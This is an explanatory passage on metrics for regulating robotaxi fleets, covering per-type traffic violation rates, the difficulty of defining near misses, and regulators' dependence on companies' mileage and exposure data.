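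One advantage of counting traffic violations is that the law already defines them. But they vary greatly in importance, so a fleet's total would mean little if it combined parking slightly too far from the curb with passing a stopped school bus. It would be more useful to publish separate rates for a few serious violations, each with its own denominator, such as illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus.

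Near misses could provide the earliest warning, but they are the hardest to define, and counting them depends most on the companies' own data. A regulator might count every case in which the car came within two seconds of hitting someone. That count would include cases where a pedestrian stepped out suddenly and the car avoided them perfectly, and it could miss a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance. NHTSA has declined to require near-miss reports because of the burden on companies.

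All of these measures also depend on mileage or other exposure data from the companies, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that only Waymo shared its mileage voluntarily. Even a regulator that judged every fleet only by its crash rate would therefore have to require more reporting. California's new reports on mileage and immobilized cars come closest to filling the gap, but someone would still have to match them with dispatch records to learn which stopped cars had an ambulance behind them.
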